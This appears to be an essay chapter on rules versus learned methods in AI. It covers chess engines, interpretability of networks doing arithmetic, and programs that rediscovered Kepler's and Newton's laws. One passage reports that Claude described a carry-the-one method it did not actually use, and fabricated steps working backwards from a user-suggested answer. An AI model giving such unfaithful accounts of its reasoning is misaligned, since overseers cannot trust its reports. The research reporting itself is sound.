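Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used chess as an example in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that can use ever more computing power, above all search and learning. In his view, building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can hinder further progress. Sutton wrote that researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

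The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful learning systems contain a lot of human design. For instance, the designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also have to collect the training data and choose a suitable network. Brooks wanted to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity and electricity, and he doubted that computing power would go on getting cheaper as quickly as before.

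Deep Blue fits Sutton's argument only in part, since its search relied on 8,000 hand-designed features. Stockfish's evaluation is a better example. After years of work on the hand-written function, adding a neural network raised the engine's rating by about 90 Elo points at once, and the hand-written code then contributed almost nothing to its strength.

Stockfish's developers have since put some chess knowledge back. They gave the network extra inputs for which pieces are under threat in Stockfish 18, and for pairs of pawns in version 19. Hand-written evaluation functions had long counted threats and pawn structure. The developers chose to add these features, but training now determines how much they are worth.

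Stockfish's search supports Brooks more strongly, because it still uses many hand-written heuristics. One is null-move pruning, which works because making a move is nearly always better than passing. The engine lets one side pass and searches a little further. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine skips the rest of the branch.

This rule fails in positions where every legal move makes things worse, which are common in endings with only kings and pawns. Programmers therefore add a condition that turns the rule off in such endings, just as Lenat's rule about falling objects needs an exception for hot ones. Another heuristic, late move reduction, makes the engine search moves near the end of its list less deeply unless one of them looks unexpectedly good. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, both heuristics can make the engine miss the best move,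 but they are worth the risk because they let it search much deeper elsewhere.

Sutton could reply that these rules mostly decide where to use computing power and contain little knowledge of good chess. Learning can also guide search, as Leela's network does by supplying probabilities. Yet Leela finished behind Stockfish in several recent competitions, including one in January 2026. These results are not a controlled comparison, because Leela uses graphics processors and has a much larger network. But seven years after Sutton's essay, the strongest engine still uses hand-written search rules, and its developers continue to improve them.

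In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was unsure whether language models were an example of his lesson. They use enormous computing power but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. He thought they learned to imitate people and lacked a real goal, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Chess gives some support to the distinction between imitating another engine and learning from one's own games. Ruoss's network imitated Stockfish's evaluations and stayed weaker than Stockfish, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games and beat Stockfish 8 by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match. But the current Stockfish network learns from Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish, which combines that network with a fast search, has finished ahead of Leela.

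## Addition rules found inside trained networks

In the chess studies, researchers could show that a network contained information about king safety or future moves, but they could not write down the rule it used to choose a move. Researchers have written down such rules for small enough tasks. Addition suits this work because there are several known ways to add two numbers, and researchers can compare them with what they find in the weights.

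### Memorising first, generalising later

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The sum 70 + 60 is 130, which is one full circuit and 17 more, so the answer is 17. The hand-written rule takes two lines:

IF a + b is less than 113, THEN answer a + b.

IF a + b is 113 or more, THEN answer a + b − 113.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, few enough for a network to memorise the answer to every pair in its training set.

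Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind, with 97 in place of 113. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Their best-known run used division, with half of the table as training data. The network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get the held-back half right. By the usual standard it had overfitted long before then, and many people would have stopped the training. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

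The delay depends on the amount of training data. In a related task, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. On some tasks, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed. For the formula x³ + xy² + y, they memorised as much as 95% of the table and still failed on the rest.

### The rule in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it does so. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830. The network had memorised these after about 1,400 rounds of training and began to answer the other pairs correctly after around 10,000.

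This single-layer transformer first turns each input into a list of 128 numbers. A component called attention then combines information about the two inputs and passes the result to 512 units, each of which outputs its weighted total, or zero if that total is negative. The final weights convert these outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

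Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds angles. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. In other words, each step from one number to the next turns the circle by k/113 of a full turn. If A, B and C are the angles for a, b and a possible answer c, the procedure is as follows:

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of A and of B.
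2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of A + B, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. This equals cos(A + B − C), or cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only if c is the right answer. Adding 113 brings the angle back to where it started, so the network doesn't need a separate rule for sums of 113 or more.

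For 70 + 60 with a frequency of 14, each step is 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°. Seventy steps make 980/113 turns, which is eight full turns and 76/113 of another. Sixty steps make seven full turns and 49/113 of another.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 242.1° | −0.468 | −0.884 |
| 60 | 156.1° | −0.914 | 0.405 |

The first identity gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405), or about 0.79, for the cosine of the combined angle. The second gives about 0.62 for its sine. The combined angle is therefore 38.2°, which is exactly the angle of 17 on the circle, so 17 scores 1.

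However, 25 scores 0.998. Eight steps of 14/113 add up to 112/113 of a turn, so 17 and 25 are almost in the same place on the circle. The slightest inaccuracy in the network's arithmetic could make 25 win. This is why the network needs several frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five, and if they all count equally, the scores are:

| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 | 33 |
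|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 puts 25 almost opposite 17, which removes 25's advantage. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 33 and 1, which are both 16 away from the correct answer, 17, and score only about half as much.

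The frequencies depend on the random starting weights. Four other training runs produced the same procedure with three or four frequencies, most of them different. A programmer would be unlikely to think of adding this way, but the procedure gives the same answers as the two written lines.

### Removing parts of the network

To check that the network used this procedure, Nanda and colleagues deleted or replaced parts of its computation (ablation) and measured how much worse it performed.

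Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten components that carry the cosines and sines from the output of the 512 units raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

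Together, these tests leave little of the network's behaviour unexplained. They also required a lot of manual work for one small network and one task.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss with only these frequencies and again without them, and found three phases:

| Rounds of training | Change inside the network | Answers to held-back pairs |
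|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies | Wrong |
| 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric procedure gradually forms | Still wrong |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Soon almost all correct |

The sudden improvement in the network's answers therefore came after thousands of rounds of gradual change. For most of that time the general rule was already taking shape, but the memorised answers outweighed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, points out that measures of this kind usually come from analysing the finished network. They can explain a sudden change afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when it would happen.

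### Why the general rule wins

After 1,400 rounds the network already gave the right answers for the training pairs, but training could still change it, partly because of weight decay. This common technique adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, so training can still lower the loss by finding smaller weights that give the same answers.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that the network contains two circuits, or parts that each do a particular job. One memorises and the other follows the general rule. A circuit is efficient if it can give the right answers a high score with small weights, and weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

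Whether memorising or the general rule needs smaller weights depends on the size of the training set. Suppose, for illustration, that each memorised pair adds 1 to the sum of the squared weights, while the general rule adds 1,200 however many pairs there are. Memorising then gives the smaller sum for 1,000 training pairs, but the rule gives a much smaller one for 3,830. The two sums are equal at a critical size, which in this example is 1,200 pairs.

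The memorising circuit comes first because it is faster to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simple simulation of two competing circuits. Generalisation was delayed when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. If the general circuit was less efficient, it never replaced the memorising circuit, and if both were learned equally fast, generalisation came without a delay.

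The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a set below the critical size, because memorising then becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this with a network that got every pair right. When they continued training it on a small enough part of the same data, its accuracy on the pairs left out fell to almost zero, an effect they called "ungrokking". The smaller training set contained no examples that contradicted the rule, and the network had no new task to learn. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the result, as the theory predicted.

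Unlike a learned rule, a hand-written rule doesn't depend on how many examples the program is given. MYCIN's rules would have stayed the same even if the program had been used on only three more patients.

Near the critical size, the theory allows a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended with intermediate accuracy on the held-back pairs, including one that got 83% correct.

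These successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Power's best-known run had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent has a built-in tendency with a similar effect. Nanda's networks, by contrast, did not generalise without weight decay or some other measure against overfitting.

The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of the weights to produce the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data and has no circuits in the usual sense. They suggest that it may occur in any method that looks for a solution by weighing complexity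 against error.

### A different way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they did not all learn the same procedure. Some used Nanda's procedure, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used one that nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza.

An ordinary clock face with 12 hours is enough to explain it. The Pizza procedure starts from the point halfway between the two numbers:

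- 1 + 3 = 4, and the halfway point lies in the direction of 2.
- 12 + 4 = 16, which is 4 o'clock, and the halfway point again lies in the direction of 2.
- 7 + 9 = 16, which is also 4 o'clock, and the halfway point lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite 2.

The halfway point of every pair that adds up to 4 is on the line through 2 and 8. Each of the other sums has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line is closest to the halfway point. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

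This procedure fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The centre lies on every line, so the network can't distinguish these pairs. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other in Zhong's networks, but many pairs are nearly opposite. The solution is again to use several circles with different frequencies. When the researchers left a Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of the pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

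In a Pizza network, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. This weakness also helped to identify the procedure, because the Clock formula gives no such dependence. For one network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for only 75%.

A network's design influences which procedure it learns. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use. Networks with little attention learned the Pizza, those with more learned the Clock, and some appeared to use a mixture.

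Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly arranged the numbers in clear circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

All these networks had the same task and gave the same answers, so their answers could not show which procedure each one used. Pinker and Prince had faced a similar difficulty with the past tense. Gavin McCracken and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the procedures are versions of one more abstract method. Whether there are several rules or one may therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

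### The bag of heuristics

The networks described so far learned only arithmetic, from a few thousand examples. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, along with everything else.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which the models processed each number and the answer as a single symbol. They first used activation patching, the technique Jenner's team used on the chess network, and found that a few attention components copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position. There, units in the middle and later layers raise the score of the right answer.

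In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the whole model's performance, on a measure based on the score of the right answer. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the units in each layer, were enough to get close to that.

Many of these units responded to patterns that people can recognise. One activated on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, one of the numbers in the problem was even. Nikankin and colleagues call such units heuristics, and their combination a "bag of heuristics".

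Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer, as a simplified example shows. For 226 − 68, suppose one unit supports every number from 150 to 180, another every number that ends in 8, and a third every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Three numbers satisfy the first two rules: 158, 168 and 178. Only 158 also satisfies the third, so it gets the highest total. MYCIN added up support from its hand-written rules in a similar way.

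The researchers measured how common such units were by first inspecting the activity patterns by eye and listing the types of heuristic they found. A program then compared the problems that activated each unit most strongly with the problems each heuristic should cover. A unit counted as an example of a heuristic if the overlap was greater than 60%. For each of the four arithmetic operations, 91% of the 3,200 most important units fitted at least one type.

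Two experiments tested whether the model actually relied on these units:

- The researchers switched off all the units of one type. On problems to which that heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. On other problems it usually fell less.
- They picked a problem, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and switched off the units that fitted those heuristics best. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of other heuristic units. In Pythia, 25 units per layer were enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

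The first result shows that no single heuristic is indispensable, because others still support the right answer, and the second shows that the model does need them collectively. Their exact share of the model's accuracy is less clear, because the 96% figure covers all the parts that the researchers identified, including the attention components and units that fit no type.

The bag of heuristics also produces wrong answers. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not appear to explain the errors. On the problems it got wrong, the heuristics gave the right answer somewhat less support in total. A unit for even numbers, for instance, may respond to most even numbers but not to 226.

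Unlike Nanda's network, Pythia showed no sign of switching suddenly between methods. Its heuristics built up gradually and already produced most of its correct answers at the earliest stage the researchers examined. The researchers warn that people chose the types of heuristic, so the classification may reflect human ideas about numbers. Models that process numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

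### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined almost the same models and described a method much more like the Clock. In their test of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

The researchers found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles and a straight line, a shape they call a helix. The circles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, adding the positions on each circle gives the following:

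| Numbers per turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Ends in 95 |

The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195. In principle, the line and the largest circle would be enough, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart. The smaller circles help distinguish these neighbours, much as the extra frequencies do in Nanda's network. These circles also fit the decimal system, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

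To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied activation patching to GPT-J. Into a sum with the wrong first number, they inserted either all the internal numbers for the right one or only the nine that describe the helix, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. If the helix contains what the model needs, both should have nearly the same effect. They also tried this with other tasks:

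| Task | Rise with all the internal numbers | Rise with the helix only |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 |

The helix does well for addition and subtraction. It does less well for multiplication, so the model probably uses other information about numbers there.

In GPT-J, attention components mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. The evidence for the sum's helix is strong, because nine numbers describe the model's internal state at that point surprisingly well. That evidence does not by itself show exactly how the model combines the two helices into one.

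### Two routes to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for parts of the model from "features", components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They then traced which features influenced one another and the answer, and checked some of these connections by changing features in the model itself.

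They found that the model adds by two parallel routes. One estimates the approximate size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that leads to answers ending in 5. The answer is 95, the only number that is close to the estimate and ends in 5. The model does not seem to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

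The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as lists of references where the year of a journal depends on its volume number. The model had therefore learned something more general than the answers to arithmetic exercises. But Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### One procedure or many rules

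The measurements in the two studies of open models are easier to reconcile than their seemingly contradictory titles, in which Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models use an algorithm for arithmetic and Kantamneni and Tegmark name one. A unit that responds to even numbers could use the circle that repeats every two numbers, and a unit that supports results from 150 to 180 could use the line and the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the units that turn these representations into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns play a part, and object only to treating them as the whole mechanism.

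Claude's two routes to a sum could fit either description. One finds the last digit using a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and the other estimates the sum in a way that resembles a heuristic for a range of results.

Researchers still disagree about whether the units amount to one general procedure. Such a procedure should treat all pairs of numbers alike, apart from random errors. The gaps that Nikankin and colleagues found in individual heuristics suggest that the units don't work this way. But their study covered four operations and numbers up to 1,000, whereas the trigonometric account is strongest for addition below 100. These models most likely have an orderly representation of numbers and a less orderly collection of units that use it.

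*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which replaced one number or the operation inside a model with that of another problem, concludes that there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether a model uses the same units when a problem appears in symbols, in words or as program code. This is a useful test because a general procedure for addition should not depend on how the problem is written. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) looks for a representation of numbers that different operations and forms of input share.

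### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is a correct way to add, but it doesn't match the two routes the researchers had traced.

This is probably because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Its training text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry the 1, and the model learned to produce similar ones. The text doesn't explain how the model should compute its next word, so training had to find weights that do this. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic describes the resulting strategies as "inscrutable" to the model's developers.

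The Dreyfuses thought that human experts had a similar problem when an interviewer pressed them for rules. MYCIN's explanations were more dependable in this respect because the program listed the rules it had applied.

Claude answered 36 + 59 at once and explained its method later. If a model writes out its steps before it answers, the answer can depend on them, so the written steps may be closer to the real method, but they are still not a reliable guide. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to calculate with a cosine that it could not easily work out, and the user suggested an answer. Claude worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

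## Planetary orbits and the search for Newton's law

The researchers who studied addition knew the correct rule in advance and looked for it in the network. Finding a law that explains the observed positions of the planets is harder. Johannes Kepler announced in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one of the two points, called foci, that define it. In 1687, Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Several programs have since tried to repeat either Kepler's step or Newton's.

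### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

Peirce considered Kepler's work on Mars a model of abduction, which he also called retroduction. Kepler had the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of where Mars appeared in the sky. These gave directions as seen from a moving Earth, not positions in space. In *Kinds of Reasoning*, Peirce describes how Kepler proceeded from there:

1. Kepler suspected that the sun, which is huge and close to the centre of the system, had something to do with making the planets move. He therefore worked from the true position of the sun instead of the averaged one that astronomers had used.
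2. This gave him a theory that fitted the longitude of Mars on all 13 occasions when observers had seen it directly opposite the sun. The theory got the planet's latitude wrong, however, and failed at other times.
3. He revised the theory until it came within 8 minutes of arc of the observations, about a quarter of the moon's width. Only Tycho's observations were accurate enough to show that this was still an error.
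4. Mars also moved too fast in certain parts of its orbit. Either Kepler's rule for its speed was wrong or the orbit was narrower than a circle, and he showed that it was the orbit.

Peirce called Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars "the greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed". According to a Peirce manuscript reproduced on the transcription website FromThePage, Kepler noticed that the longitudes of Mars were what they would be if the planet moved in an ellipse. He thought the idea worth testing against other observations, such as the latitudes, but did not conclude that it was true. Peirce wrote of this step, "This was an Abduction".

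The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that Kepler had only described the facts, like a sailor who follows a coast back to where he started and calls the land an island, a word that sums up what he has seen. In Mill's view, the only real inference was that Mars would stay on the same path in future. William Whewell, a historian of science, objected that any competent astronomer could have made that inference. According to *Whewell on Kepler on the Orbit of Mars*, Whewell thought the talent lay in inventing the right concept for the facts.

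Peirce replied to Mill that Kepler never had the positions of Mars in space, so he could not trace the orbit as a sailor traces a coast. This is convincing about Kepler, but the programs below all received distances or positions in space, so Mill's description fits them much better.

### BACON's route to the third law

Kepler published another law in 1619. If D is a planet's average distance from the sun and P is its period, the time it takes to orbit once, then D³/P² is the same for every planet. The computer scientist Pat Langley wrote a program in 1977 that could find such laws. He called it BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, and developed it further with Herbert Simon and others.

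The first version relied on explicit heuristics:

- IF two quantities rise together, THEN consider their ratio.
- IF one quantity rises while another falls, THEN consider their product.
- IF a quantity is constant, THEN report it as a law.

In *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the program and show how it finds the third law for three invented planets:

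| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D²/P² | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.111 | 1 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program takes their ratio, D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P rises with D, but their ratio is D/P, which the program already has. D²/P also rises with P, and this ratio is new: D²/P².
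4. D²/P² falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets.

A program that compared D/P with D²/P after the second step would finish sooner, because their product is D³/P². In either case, nobody has to tell the program that the law involves a cube and a square. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version found the ideal gas law with similar heuristics, and that it could discover and ignore irrelevant variables.

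### The help BACON received

The program started with two columns of numbers, distance and period, that somebody had already chosen. Kepler had to work out that these were the quantities to compare, rather than a planet's size, brightness or colour. Even the distances depended on a good deal of theory, because astronomers could not measure them directly and calculated them by assuming that the planets circle the sun.

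The numbers were also perfectly clean, which real ones are not, even with modern measurements. In units of the Earth's distance and the Earth's year, Mercury has a distance of 0.387 and a period of 0.241, Mars has 1.524 and 1.881, and Jupiter has 5.203 and 11.862. D³/P² is then 0.998 for Mercury, 1.000 for Mars and 1.001 for Jupiter. A program that requires exact equality would miss the law, so it needs a tolerance. Miller and Banerjee's version accepts a quantity as constant if every value is within a set percentage of the average. With a tolerance of 30%, it would accept 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25 as the same number and report laws that do not exist.

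*The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes BACON.6, a version that copes better with noise. The user tells it which forms a law may take, for example y = ax² + bx + c. The program tries 1, 0 and −1 for each coefficient, keeps the combinations that fit best, and adjusts them by 0.5, then by 0.25, and so on. It uses the data only to test formulas, not to suggest them, so a few inaccurate values do little harm, but the user has to supply even more of the answer.

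*Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a Dutch article on the promises and disappointments of AI in scientific discovery, says BACON was meant both to explain how past scientists had reached their laws and to make discoveries itself. Critics have shown that BACON's planetary data do not match the data Kepler had, which undermines the historical explanation. Langley and colleagues had a partial answer in their 1984 paper, where they wrote that they wanted methods sufficient for making such discoveries and did not mean to account for historical details.

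An experiment with people supports that more modest claim. According to *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, researchers gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Once someone has prepared the two columns, some ordinary people can evidently find the law, as can a simple program.

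### From periods to a force

Kepler's third law describes the orbits without explaining them. For circular orbits, getting from there to Newton's force takes only a few lines. A planet at distance D covers 2πD in each period P, so its speed is 2πD/P. An object moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre by its speed squared divided by the radius:

acceleration = (2πD/P)²/D = 4π²D/P²

If D³/P² equals a constant k, then 1/P² equals k/D³, and so:

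acceleration = 4π²k/D²

A planet twice as far from the sun accelerates towards it a quarter as much. By Newton's second law, force is mass times acceleration, so the force also falls off with the square of the distance. Conversely, one can derive Kepler's third law from the force. *The Use of Hypotheses in Determining Distances* makes the related point that each law provides evidence for the other.

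Unlike Kepler's laws, Newton's law covers falling objects on Earth and the small pulls between planets that make their orbits depart slightly from ellipses. BACON could not have found Newton's law from its two columns, because its heuristics only combined the quantities it had, which did not include force or mass.

### Newton's law from a network with physics built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from real data by combining a trained network with a search for formulas. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had proposed the same combination to turn a network's implicit knowledge into explicit laws.

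The data came from NASA and covered the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals. The researchers used 30 years for training and the next three for checking. Their program had one adjustable number for each body and a neural network that took the numbers of two bodies and the displacement between them. It predicted every body's acceleration as follows:

1. For each pair, the network computes three numbers, which stand for the force on one of the bodies.
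2. The program gives the other body the same force in the opposite direction. This is Newton's third law.
3. It adds up all the forces on a body and divides the total by that body's number. This is Newton's second law, so the number plays the part of a mass.

Training adjusted the network's weights and the 31 numbers together, except the sun's number, which the researchers fixed at 1. They also randomly rotated the data for the whole solar system during training so that the network would not treat any direction as special.

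The predicted accelerations had an error of about 0.2%. The masses were wrong by 9.1% on average, and the errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The data limit how well these masses can be estimated. The sun pulls more strongly on a heavier planet, but the planet is harder to move in the same proportion, so its mass cancels out of its own motion and can be inferred only from its effect on other bodies.

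The network could now compute forces, but its weights did not amount to a readable law. To find one, Lemos and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Their program, PySR, combines variables, constants and operations into candidate formulas and varies them. It scores each formula by how much accuracy it gains over the next simpler candidate, relative to the added complexity. Favouring simpler formulas guards against overfitting. The number of candidates grows quickly with length, and ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten.

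PySR tested more than a hundred million formulas on 500 examples of the network's forces. The one with the best score was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. Dividing a displacement of length r by r³ leaves 1/r², so this is Newton's law. When the researchers put the formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

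Lemos and colleagues state that this depended on the assumptions they built into the program, which were that forces act between pairs of bodies, that these forces are equal and opposite, and that each body has a single number measuring its resistance to acceleration. The program still had to find that the force grows with the product of the masses and falls with the square of the distance. That is a substantial part of the law, but much of Newton's work was already built in through his second and third laws.

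Miller and Banerjee compared PySR with their rebuilt BACON on a law of electrical circuits, using only 27 data points. As soon as they added noise, PySR failed to find the correct form, while BACON found it with its few heuristics. PySR did better on larger and noisier data sets.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A more ambitious hope is that a network will find the law without such help, just by learning to predict. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a transformer of 109 million weights. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals. The transformer had to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word. To represent positions as symbols, the researchers divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins and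 gave each bin its own symbol.

The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Guessing that a planet stays where it is gives 99.8% less squared error than guessing the average position in its orbit. But the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-in-place guess, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

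Vafa and colleagues then tested the network's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others when several fit the examples. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should be biased towards rules about positions, speeds and masses, since these determine how a system develops. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of those quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each by continuing its training on the new examples. The copies often gave different answers for systems in nearly the same state, and similar answers for systems in very different states.

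A more direct test used forces. The researchers gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and fine-tuned it to predict the rest. It did so poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five random samples. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them:

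| Sample | Recovered formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the formulas may differ simply because PySR has to return one even if no short formula fits. The table is therefore good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but weak evidence that it had learned five other laws.

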